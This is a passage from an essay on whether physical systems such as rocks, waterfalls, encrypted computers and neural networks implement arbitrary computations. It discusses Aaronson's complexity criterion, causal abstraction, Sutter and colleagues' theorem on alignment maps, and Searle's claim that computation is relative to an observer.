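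Stoica demonstrates this with two friends who want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. His program checks only the case where one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. A decoding step then turns this result into the result for any other division. If the other friend receives the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin, the difference falls by twice 30 cents, to zero, so the division is fair. He thinks the program had already computed this answer in encrypted form. A sceptic can reply that the decoding step uses the values of the coins and does the arithmetic itself.

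Stoica's labels also break Chalmers's rule that we must read each part of the system separately, because what the stored total of 60 now stands for depends on the cells that record who got which coin. Stoica rejects the rule because he thinks that no universal machine could exist if a machine had to share the structure of whatever it simulates. But Chalmers allows a region of many cells to stand for a single component, and simulations often work this way.

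If a computer that thinks must have many contradictory minds at once, Stoica says, either the same is true of us or thinking is not computation. He gives a probabilistic argument that human minds are not ambiguous in this way, and concludes that they are not computations. A functionalist who keeps Chalmers's rule can resist the claim that a thinking computer must have many contradictory minds. A device needs four voltage bands to run two unrelated programs on the same wires and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to run ten, and its gates must reliably tell all the bands apart. Extra minds of this kind would therefore be rare, and would occur mostly in machines built to have them.

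## The waterfall that plays chess: how much work the mapping does

Chalmers restricts maps by what the system would have done under other conditions and whether it has a separate region for each part of the program. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead considers how much computing it takes to use the map.

His example is a natural waterfall, such as Niagara Falls. If the laws of physics are reversible, two different starting states of the water never lead to the same final state. Suppose we pick a million starting states, s1, s2 and so on, which lead to the final states t1, t2 and so on. We also pick any way of shuffling the numbers from 1 to a million, for example one that sends 1 to 5, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. We label each starting state with its own number, and the final state it leads to with the number the shuffle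 sends that number to, so s1 is labelled 1 and t1 is labelled 5. Whatever number the water starts from, it then ends at the number the shuffle requires. The shuffle could represent a program for playing chess, factoring numbers or simulating a different waterfall.

Putnam's map for the rock covers one run, but the waterfall map covers a million starting states. If the water had started from s2 instead of s1, it would still have reached the right result, so the counterfactual condition doesn't easily exclude the waterfall. Chalmers could object that the water has no separate parts that match the parts of a chess program. Aaronson thinks there is a simpler answer.

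### Maps that relabel and maps that solve

To get a chess move from the waterfall, we would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and translate the final state into a move. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure a *reduction*. It solves one problem by translating it into another, using something that solves the other problem, and translating the answer back.

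Suppose we have a machine that can only square numbers, and we want to know 43 × 37. Half the sum of the two numbers is 40, and half their difference is 3. The machine squares these to get 1,600 and 9, and 1,600 − 9 = 1,591, the answer. The machine did the squaring and we only had to add, subtract and halve, so even someone who couldn't multiply could use the machine to find the product.

Now suppose we want the prime factors of 1,591, and we have a factoring machine that works in binary and a waterfall.

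| Step | Factoring machine | Waterfall |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question | 1591 becomes 11000110111 | 1591 becomes s1 |
| Let the device run | 11000110111 leads to 100101 and 101011 | s1 leads to t1 |
| Translate the answer | 100101 becomes 37 and 101011 becomes 43 | t1 becomes "37 and 43" |

The map for the factoring machine only relabels its states. We find the binary digits of 1,591 by halving it eleven times and noting the remainders, and the same rule works for every whole number. For the waterfall, we had to know the factors before we could label t1. Trying each prime in turn, we would find the first factor, 37, on the twelfth try. If we next want the factors of 1,593 and the water goes from s2 to t2, we can't read t2 until we have factored 1,593 ourselves, so the water doesn't help us find them.

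### Aaronson's test

Aaronson compares chess programs that can consult the waterfall with programs that can't. Those that can may do so as often as they like, using each result to decide how to set up the water next. He conjectures that for every program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. If so, a program that seems to get its moves from the water is working them out itself. A program that could consult a chess computer, by contrast, could leave nearly all the computation to it.

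Nobody has proved the conjecture, and doing so would require detailed knowledge of waterfall physics. But it would be very surprising if falling water made good chess moves easier to find. Aaronson regards the test as independent of any observer because it depends on which programs exist and how fast they run.

Aaronson allows only "reasonable" ways of writing down the water's states. This might seem to assume his conclusion, but he replies that every computational problem involves some assumption about how we write the question and the answer. If every number were already written as a product of primes, factoring would be trivial, but we wouldn't have learned anything about factoring. Likewise, if we had to solve chess problems just to write down the state of the water, we would no longer be studying only the water.

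The test works less well for easy problems. Computing AND takes almost no work, so access to an AND gate hardly helps a program. Applied literally, the test implies that a real AND gate doesn't compute AND.

Computer scientists met a similar difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a reduction may itself take polynomial time, then every one of these problems counts as the hardest, because the reduction can solve the problem by itself. They therefore allow only weaker reductions, such as ones that use very little working memory. Aaronson concludes that calling a chess computation equivalent to a waterfall is meaningful only if the translation is too weak to solve either problem by itself. Similarly, if the translation for an AND gate may only relabel each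 wire separately, it can't compute AND, so the gate must be computing it.

### The bag of popcorn

David Manheim used this argument against several triviality arguments in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Mike Johnson had imagined someone shaking a bag of popcorn. Under one map the moving kernels simulate a person in agony, but under others they don't. Johnson thinks a functionalist therefore can't say whether shaking the bag tortured anyone.

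Manheim answers that if the popcorn runs the program, so does the list of whole numbers, since we can match the first step of any program to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Nobody thinks whole numbers compute anything. To write down which program state each number stands for, we must first run the program somewhere else.

In the comments he describes how one would match a sandstorm to a mind. Suppose part of the mind's state is 0110 at first and 1011 later, and we read 1010 and then 0011 from the positions of the sand. We compare the two strings at each moment digit by digit and write 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1100 and then 1000. If we flip the sand's digits wherever these new strings have a 1, we get 0110 and then 1011, the states of the mind. But we needed the mind's states to find 1100 and 1000, and any other sand would have worked as well.

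Manheim adds that a map for every Turing machine would have to determine which machines halt, and no program can do that. This point is weaker because Putnam matches only a finite stretch of one run. As a commenter pointed out, we could also restrict the argument to programs we can run.

Other commenters objected that the map does nothing to make the popcorn move. The popcorn moves whether or not anyone has a map, whereas the man in Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in a language he doesn't understand by following a book of rules, needs the book in order to act. One commenter argued that if the right computation produces consciousness, it is enough that a suitable map exists in principle, since brains could be conscious without anyone first writing down a map from neurons to program states.

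Manheim replied that a computation takes place where and when someone carries it out, even if somebody reads the results later. That accounts for the work when a person makes such a map, but the objection is a good one, because on the simple mapping account a system runs a program if a suitable map exists, whether or not anyone has made it. The criterion therefore has to concern the map itself rather than the work of making it. Another commenter suggested a criterion of roughly this kind, under which the time taken to translate inputs and outputs could grow at most with the square of the input's length, and no faster than the object's own running time. Many different programs would still fit the same object, but all would be roughly similar in difficulty. Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word for what he had done to the general claim that we can't tell what computes.

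### Weighting maps by simplicity

On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik proposes counting every map but giving complicated ones less weight. He imagines five gas molecules that stand for a tiny Turing machine. Three stand for squares of the tape, one for the machine's state and one for the position of its head. Wherever a molecule is at a given moment, we declare that this exact position means, say, that the third square holds 0. After three moments the gas has gone through three steps of the machine, but we had to specify a separate meaning for every molecule at every moment. For an ordinary computer, one rule for reading voltages covers every part of the machine.

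Tomasik suggests measuring a map's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a full description of the physical states into a description of the computation. This length, K, is the map's *Kolmogorov complexity*. The map gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and twenty extra bits reduce it to about a millionth. To judge how much a system matters morally, he multiplies the value of each computation by the weight of the map that yields it and adds up the results. The counterfactual condition can also affect the weight, but Tomasik doesn't require it, because he shares Bishop's doubt that steps a machine never takes could determine what it experiences. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* also ranks rival maps by Kolmogorov complexity, but requires the counterfactual condition.

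Tomasik points out a drawback of giving more weight to shorter maps. Any process runs a program with two states if we assign everything before noon to the first state and everything after noon to the second. This map is very short, so every object gets a high weight for running a program that does almost nothing. He suggests that such programs may have too little value to affect the total, but he also takes seriously the possibility that together they matter more than human minds, because there are so many of them. He considers correcting the bias by favouring computations that also predict the system's physical details. But then the laws of physics would probably get the most weight, rather than the more mind-like computations a functionalist was looking for.

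Another problem with penalizing only the map's length is that a short program can take a very long time to run. A program that searches every possible continuation of a chess game is short, so the waterfall's map could include it, and the penalty would do little to stop the waterfall from counting as a chess player. The penalty works better for human minds. The program of a human mind is presumably enormously long, so a map that supplied all of it to a rock would be too, whereas a map for a brain could be much shorter because the neurons already implement most of the program.

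### The robust mapping account

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini compare the information on the two sides of a map instead of limiting its length or speed. Their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) defends a *robust mapping account*, on which the physical states, not the map, must supply the structure of the computation. The central requirement is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the program state it maps to. *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* calls this *physical-computational equivalence*.

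Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial fails this requirement. When the clock and the dial are both at 2, written [2,2], the rock counts as being in the traffic light's red state. A red light could have come from amber or from flashing, but the rock can only have reached [2,2] from [1,2], which counts as flashing. Its physical state therefore carries more information about the run than "red" does. An ordinary chip avoids this problem because, as Chalmers pointed out, its cells can discard information about their past.

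Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, lists the criteria in full. The system's lawful behaviour must generate the program's behaviour under the map, and every step of the program must correspond to a lawful physical change. A description that meets only these two criteria is weak, one that also meets the equivalence requirement is robust, and a robust description is strong if someone could also use the system to compute. A robust description is enough for implementation. According to Kersten, Anderson and Piccinini accept that a construction inspired by Chalmers, meant to show that everything computes everything, has a weak description, but they reject the construction because it fails the equivalence requirement.

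The requirement also affects Shagrir's gate P, which computes AND or OR depending on where we put the cut-off. If we read P as an AND gate, low and middle outputs both count as 0. An AND gate outputs 0 for three pairs of inputs, but P's output is low only when both inputs are low, which count as 0 and 0. A low voltage therefore carries more information than the 0 it stands for, and the AND reading fails. The OR reading fails in the same way when the output is high. Only the full table with three voltage bands meets the requirement. Anderson and Piccinini therefore hold that physical computation is determinate. Shagrir objects that a sensor with an unnoticed third state would then perform a different computation from the other sensors in its batch.

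Aaronson's waterfall may be harder for them to exclude. When the task is a shuffle, each final state of the water corresponds to one starting state and one label, so the labels seem to carry as much information as the water does. Aaronson's test measures how hard the information in a state is to extract, which doesn't affect how much information the state contains.

Anderson and Piccinini don't use their account to defend computational functionalism. They argue that thinking involves robust computation, but that consciousness probably also requires physical qualities that no computation captures. Kersten thinks their argument against the opposing view is too quick.

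### Computing under encryption

Some computers do work that nobody can feasibly read from their states without a secret key. They use *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry was the first to achieve it. Suppose our secret key is 17, and we encrypt a number by adding the key to it, so that 3 becomes 20 and 5 becomes 22. Someone without the key adds 20 and 22 to get 42, and we subtract 17 twice to get 8. That person has added 3 and 5 without learning either number or the answer. This toy scheme is easy to break and can only add, but real schemes can carry out any computation, and the computer's states look like random digits to anyone without the key.

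An encrypted chess computer passes Aaronson's test, because encrypting a position and decrypting the computer's reply takes far less computing than finding the move ourselves. If we instead judged a map by how hard it is to construct, the computer would be no better than the popcorn. Someone who found it running and didn't have the key would need vastly more computing to read its moves than to play chess.

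Maps differ in length and in how much work they take to use. If we limit both, we classify the encrypted computer with ordinary ones.

| Map | Length | Work to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall, with a chess-solving program in the map | short | enormous |
| Waterfall, with a table of every position and its best move | enormous | small |
| Ordinary chess computer | short | small |
| Encrypted chess computer, with the key in the map | short | small |

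Tomasik's weights also change with the limits we choose for the mapping. If running time doesn't matter, a short program can try every key until one fits, so encryption hardly lowers the weight. If the program must also be fast, it has to contain the key, and 256 random bits would divide the weight by 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. But if somebody left the key beside the computer, we could count it as part of the physical system, and the program would only need to find it there, so the weight would depend on where the key was kept.

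In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson describes how his former student Andy Drucker raised this problem for minds. In Drucker's example, a computer simulates a human brain in encrypted form, and the only key is in another galaxy. Drucker wondered whether the computation produces any consciousness in our galaxy, where nobody could feasibly distinguish its states from random ones.

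In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, argues that if digital computers can be conscious at all, a homomorphically encrypted mind could be conscious even with no decryption key left anywhere. When the key is close by, encryption is just another layer of software, like a virtual machine. It is hard to believe that moving the key a centimetre further away would end the experience, and we can repeat that step until the key is a light year away. Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't matter either, since doing so couldn't affect the computer for at least a year.

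If so, there are facts about experience that nobody could feasibly work out from the present physical state of the world. Taylor sees three ways to make sense of this. Perhaps no feasible calculation could recover the experiences even from a complete account of reality. Perhaps reality can compute more powerfully than physics allows. Or perhaps reality contains information physics leaves out, such as facts about high-level patterns. One commenter, J Bostock, finds the first most natural, and sees no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. That seems right. The prime factors of a very long number depend only on the number, however hard they are to find, and a mind could depend on physics in the same way.

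Vanessa Kosoy reached the opposite conclusion in a comment on Aaronson's post. The post describes a woman, Alice, who uploads her brain to an encrypted computer but doesn't have the decryption key. On Kosoy's theory, a program is running only if the physical world would have been different had the program produced different outputs, and Alice's own knowledge determines what would have been different. Because Alice can't predict how her outputs relate to the encrypted states, she should expect to experience nothing. The theory gives a definite answer, but it makes whether the program runs depend on what someone knows.

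Whether an encrypted state is infeasible to read also depends on mathematics that is still changing. Aaronson notes in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that Gentry's first scheme rested on ideal lattices, regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum algorithm that the AI company Anthropic found for attacking some problems about structured lattices. As these problems get larger, their difficulty for a quantum computer grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The attack is still far from practical against current standards, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. But if a computer counted as conscious only when someone could feasibly read its state, a theorem about lattices could change whether we called it conscious without any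 change in the computer.

### A fact about the system or a choice

The length of a map depends on the language we write it in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which Aaronson defines as green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than the claim that they are green until 2030 and then turn blue, but the reverse is true in a language that has "grue" and its opposite "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue". Someone could invent a language in which a single word stands for Putnam's whole map from the rock to a mind.

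Pruss (2018) takes this problem seriously and knows of only one promising way to restrict the maps, which starts by describing the physical states in a truly fundamental language. If such a language exists, the restriction would be a fact about the world. Aaronson also thinks that concepts like "grue" don't fit the structure of the world, but he says that complexity theory doesn't explain why.

How much work the mapping does depends less on our choices. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave axioms for the feasibly computable functions without mentioning machines or running times. The axioms pick out exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time, which is good evidence that the boundary between feasible and infeasible computation isn't an accident of how people build computers.

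However, this boundary concerns how the work grows as problems get larger. Computer scientists have proved that no program plays perfect chess in polynomial time on boards of every size, but the ordinary board has only one size. Perfect play on it might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which is infeasible in practice but still a fixed number. A brain has a fixed size too, so to apply the criterion to one brain or one rock, we have to decide how long a map may be and how much work it may take. Neither physics nor mathematics sets these limits. The waterfall's map exceeds any sensible limit by so much that the exact choice hardly matters, but for borderline systems the answer could depend on it.

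Tomasik can accept this because he thinks we attribute consciousness to physical systems, as we attribute being a table to some pieces of wood. Any large block of matter contains the shape of a table if we imagine carving it the right way, but we still recognise tables easily. A functionalist who thinks there is always a fact about whether something is in pain has a harder choice, between accepting that pain begins at some exact length of map and conceding that it can be indeterminate whether a system is in pain.

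## Neural networks that can be matched to any algorithm

Engineers have a practical reason to ask which program an artificial neural network runs. Such a network calculates in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, and a fixed piece of arithmetic turns one layer's list into the next. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the network gives the right answers, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out this method. They can read every activation and set it to any value, which nobody can do with the neurons of a living brain.

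These researchers need a definition of implementation, and many use one that is open to a triviality argument. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task by that definition.

### Swapping values inside a network

Under this definition, called *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal values has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought. A person sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The answer is yes for two diamonds shown with two smiling faces, and also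 for a diamond and a square shown with a smile and a frown.

An obvious algorithm for this task uses three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal. If the objects are A1 to A4, gate B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and C compares B1 with B2. Geiger and colleagues also describe a small neural network that does the task by arithmetic. Its inputs x1 to x4 are each 0 or 1. The next layer has four neurons, which calculate x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3 and replace any negative result with 0. The first two neurons are both 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. The remaining layers add the first two neurons to get *a* and the last two to get *b*, then calculate |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*), again replacing a negative result with 0. The output is 0 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0.01 if only one does.

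To match the network to the algorithm, we say that B1 is 1 when the first two neurons are equal, B2 is 1 when the last two are equal, and C is 1 when the output is 0. We can then test the match with an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and let it finish.

| Run | First two neurons | Last two neurons | Output | B1, B2 → C |
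|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| Input 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| First input, with the first two neurons from the second run | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |

In the last row, changing B1 from 1 to 0 changes the algorithm's answer to 1, and the network's answer also changes to 1. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. For this network it is 100%. Researchers can use this test to check the counterfactual condition by experiment. The network also has separate neurons for B1 and B2, as Chalmers's automata with parts require.

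### Alignment maps

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because they usually spread each piece of information over many neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations *u* and *v*, and the network's later layers use *u* + *v* for one purpose and *u* − *v* for another. Neither neuron alone holds either quantity, but we can still change *u* + *v* without changing *u* − *v* by adding the same amount to both activations.

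An *alignment map* redescribes a layer in this way, using an exactly reversible conversion of the layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. We assign a group of the new numbers to each variable of the algorithm and leave the rest spare. To swap a variable, we convert the activations, replace that variable's numbers with those from another run, convert the list back into activations, and let the network continue. Researchers usually find the map by distributed alignment search, which trains the map until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions. Geiger and others used this method on a network trained to compare pairs. They couldn't find the XNOR circuit in separate groups of neurons, but they found it by rotating a layer's activations.

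A rotation is a linear map, so each new number is a weighted sum of the activations. Nearly all work in the field uses linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a language model does addition, lists three common ways of finding meaningful features in a network, all of them linear. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when nonlinear ones are allowed.

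### Sutter's theorem

Their Theorem 1 has five conditions:

1. Someone could put all the possible inputs in a numbered list, as is possible for texts or for digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
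4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

If a network and an algorithm for the task meet these conditions, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention has exactly the predicted effect.

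We can follow the proof with the XNOR circuit. Suppose we know only that a network answers correctly and meets the conditions. The task has sixteen inputs, which we number by reading them in binary, so 0, 0, 1, 0 is input 2 and 0, 1, 1, 1 is input 7. We pick a layer and design an alignment map that converts its activations into three numbers, one for B1, one for B2 and one spare. The map produces 2, 2, 2 on input 2 and 7, 7, 7 on input 7. Each number alone identifies the whole input, so we can use it to look up what B1 or B2 should be.

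If we swap B1 from input 7 into the run on input 2, the list becomes 7, 2, 2. No ordinary run produces this list, so we may choose which activations it converts back into. The algorithm gives 1 for this swap, so we choose activations from which the rest of the network also gives 1. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Since a tiny change to them doesn't alter the answer, infinitely many nearby activations also give 1, enough to give every mixed list its own activations and keep the map reversible. The full proof does this layer by layer, and it works for infinitely many inputs because there are more real numbers than inputs to label.

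The map therefore contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, so the map does the computing, as with the waterfall that plays chess. The network supplies only a different state for each input and some way of producing each answer. The numbers that record the whole input work much like the paper tape that Chalmers gave the zero-printer.

The fifth condition makes the theorem narrower than Sutter and colleagues' summary of it, which says that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. A network that translates French, for example, doesn't thereby implement a chess program. The theorem is less like Putnam's theorem about rocks than like his claim that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. It is stronger than that claim in one respect, because it also covers what the network would do after every swap.

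Chalmers could object that the new numbers aren't separate parts of the network, since each can depend on every neuron in the layer. Requiring each number to depend on its own set of neurons would exclude the map in the proof. But it would also exclude the rotation that revealed the XNOR circuit in a trained network, and most researchers think such rotations find something real.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

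A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps by training. They compared maps that only select neurons, linear maps, and nonlinear maps. Each nonlinear map was an invertible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding or widening layers.

The first task was comparing pairs of objects, each a list of four numbers, using a network with three layers of sixteen neurons. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the match to the XNOR circuit was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which would normally suggest that the network does its comparing early on. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparing happens. The most powerful maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing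 would score about 50%.

None of the three kinds of map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then works out the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The network hadn't lost the information, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs led to the same activations. A map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1,280,000 scored no higher than 55% on its own training swaps. Sutter and colleagues concluded that the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the theorem requires.

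They also found that activations lay much closer together when the inputs agreed on both comparisons. In the third layer, the closest pairs that agreed on both were about 45 times closer than the closest pairs that disagreed on a comparison. To recover the exact first object, a map must separate activations that the network has almost merged. The failure to do this arguably suggests that the network keeps the results of the comparisons and makes little use of the objects themselves.

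The other main experiment used language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of models available at several sizes and stages of training. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and only the two larger ones learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. The match was worse for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because their activations became harder for the map to use late in training.

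These results go beyond the theorem, since an untrained model doesn't solve the task. They are possible because an untrained network's activations still preserve its input. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly has different activations for every input if its numbers have unlimited precision. A powerful map can then recover the sentence from the activations, compute the answer, and output new activations that make the network give that answer.

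There were two exceptions when they repeated the experiment with five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting weights. One never learned the task, and they couldn't find a good map for another. They suspect they hadn't trained that map well enough.

### The dilemma

If we allow every map, the match reveals nothing about the network, but if we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers have found small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that store the symbols in nonlinear layers like those of an onion. But Geiger and colleagues pointed out that nobody had found an algorithm's variable stored nonlinearly in a language model trained in the usual way.

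Sutter and colleagues took a task that two different algorithms solve and trained a network to use the first, by forcing particular neurons to hold that algorithm's variables. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored almost 100% and the second about 75%. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 65%. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100% on both networks. Linear maps picked out the right algorithm, but the training had placed its variables where a linear map would find them. In a network trained without this constraint, the variables might be where a linear map would miss them.

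Interpretability researchers had already met a similar problem with *probes*, small programs trained to predict something, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to work out the grammatical role itself, so its success shows little about the network. Researchers suggested penalising complicated probes or testing them on random data, but never agreed on how complicated a probe should be.

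Sutter and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem for alignment maps either. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most powerful nonlinear maps were nearly perfect from the start. This inclined them towards linear maps, but they say they can't formally justify the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case.

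### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. They still accept the permissive definition, which allows an alignment map to be any reversible function. They distinguish good matches from bad ones by what the matches explain.

They illustrate the problem with a variant of the XNOR circuit, called M\*, which replaces gates B1 and B2 with D1 and D2. D1 compares the first pair of inputs, as B1 did, but D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. We can recover B2's value from M\* by setting it to 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. For instance, if the first two inputs match and the final answer is yes, the second two must match too. Under this map, M\* implements the XNOR circuit.

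Swaps work as well. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0. To change B1 to 0 and keep B2 as it is, we have to set D1 to 0 and D2 to 1. The output then becomes 1, as the circuit predicts, but only because we changed D2, which was already the final answer. Changing D1 alone would not have changed the output, because no part of M\* uses it.

Geiger and colleagues argue that M\* runs the XNOR circuit, though many people would disagree. They hold that a causal explanation should let us predict what would happen if we changed things, and this map does so perfectly. It even lets us change one variable and leave the others alone. But they add that a true claim about implementation may explain very little.

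The difference appears when we predict what a system will do with untested inputs. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she uses the XNOR circuit. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows, because the gate that compared the faces can now compare the arrows. If she fails, we would conclude that she never had a general ability to compare pairs. In M\*, no gate holds the result of comparing the second pair, so there is no obvious place to compare the arrows.

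Sutter and colleagues had already run a test of this kind. In their main experiment with language models, the same names could appear in the sentences used to train the map and those used to test it. When they tested on different names, even the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which testing on familiar names couldn't do. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and others, who found variables in language models with linear maps and used them to predict how the models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

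They do overstate how hard the bad maps were to find, writing that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required changes even using reversible networks with many layers. This was true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. For the others, the reversible networks usually succeeded.

An algorithm that fits a network less well can also be better for predicting what the network will do. Suppose a network uses the XNOR circuit except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. A version of the circuit with this mistake built in would match the network perfectly. But we might learn more by saying that the network runs the ordinary circuit and misrepresents one pair, especially if further training would correct the mistake.

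However, no set of tests guarantees success on the next input. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that for any match that holds on some inputs, we can construct a system that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the match on another. We therefore need some assumption about how networks learn in order to trust a prediction. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and expect the right restrictions on maps to vary by task and to differ between brains and artificial networks.

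Their account suits a science that aims to predict behaviour, but it doesn't solve the problem for computational functionalism, because whether a network has a mind shouldn't depend on what people want to predict. If implementing the right algorithm is enough for a mind, and we accept every reversible map, then any two networks that solve the same task and meet Sutter's conditions implement the same algorithms for it, so functionalism leads to behaviourism, as Putnam said it would.

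### Fixing the maps in advance

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to limit the maps. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) doesn't train a map. It simplifies a network by keeping only some of its neurons, and each variable of the simplified version is the activation of a neuron that it keeps, so a high score can't come from a clever map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows a network and an algorithm to have many alignment maps, but also requires that linear maps of limited strength connect the activations to the algorithm's variables in both directions.

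*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) keeps linear maps but doesn't require one algorithm to cover every input. It links two inputs if swapping values between them works in both directions, then looks for groups with at least 98% of the possible links. The algorithm doesn't yet explain the inputs outside these groups. This is more useful than a single average score, which could be high even if the algorithm failed completely on some kinds of input.

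Another way to avoid the theorem is to ask about particular components. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, swapped the outputs of *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They looked for the smallest set of heads that was enough to change the model's answer to the one the swap called for. They compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random starting weights. One run needed a single head and another needed five, though the two models were right 99% and 97% of the time. With unrestricted maps, we could have matched both models to the same algorithms and missed this difference.

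He and colleagues also worked out how many swaps it takes to establish such a claim with a given level of confidence. They applied this to seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested. But their method shows which components carry an answer without identifying the algorithm those components run. One head and five heads could carry out the same steps, and to find out whether they do, we would again need a map from their activations to the variables of an algorithm.

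## Searle's wall and Lerchner's voltage trace: is computation relative to an observer?

Someone had to choose each of the maps that match a rock, a waterfall or a neural network to a program. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that the same is true of a laptop, and that computation is therefore not a physical feature of anything. He thought two related questions were easy. He said the mind is not a program, because a program consists only of formal rules for handling symbols, or *syntax*, and the man in his Chinese room follows such rules without understanding Chinese. He also said a computer can simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. The harder question, the one in his title, was whether the brain is itself a computer, in the way that the heart is a pump.

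### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle began with Turing's machine, which rewrites 0s and 1s. A home computer contains no 0s or 1s, only voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. Anything else that people can treat this way would do as well. Ned Block had pointed out that a gate could work with 4 volts and 7 volts, or with a cat that strains at its leash and pulls something open. Other writers proposed water pipes and trained pigeons. Defenders of the computer model of the mind liked such examples because they suggested that a mind doesn't need neurons.

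Searle thought the examples should have worried them. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but nobody thinks you could make one out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to have certain physical effects. On this definition, a computer only needs states that someone can label with 0s and 1s, and every object has those.

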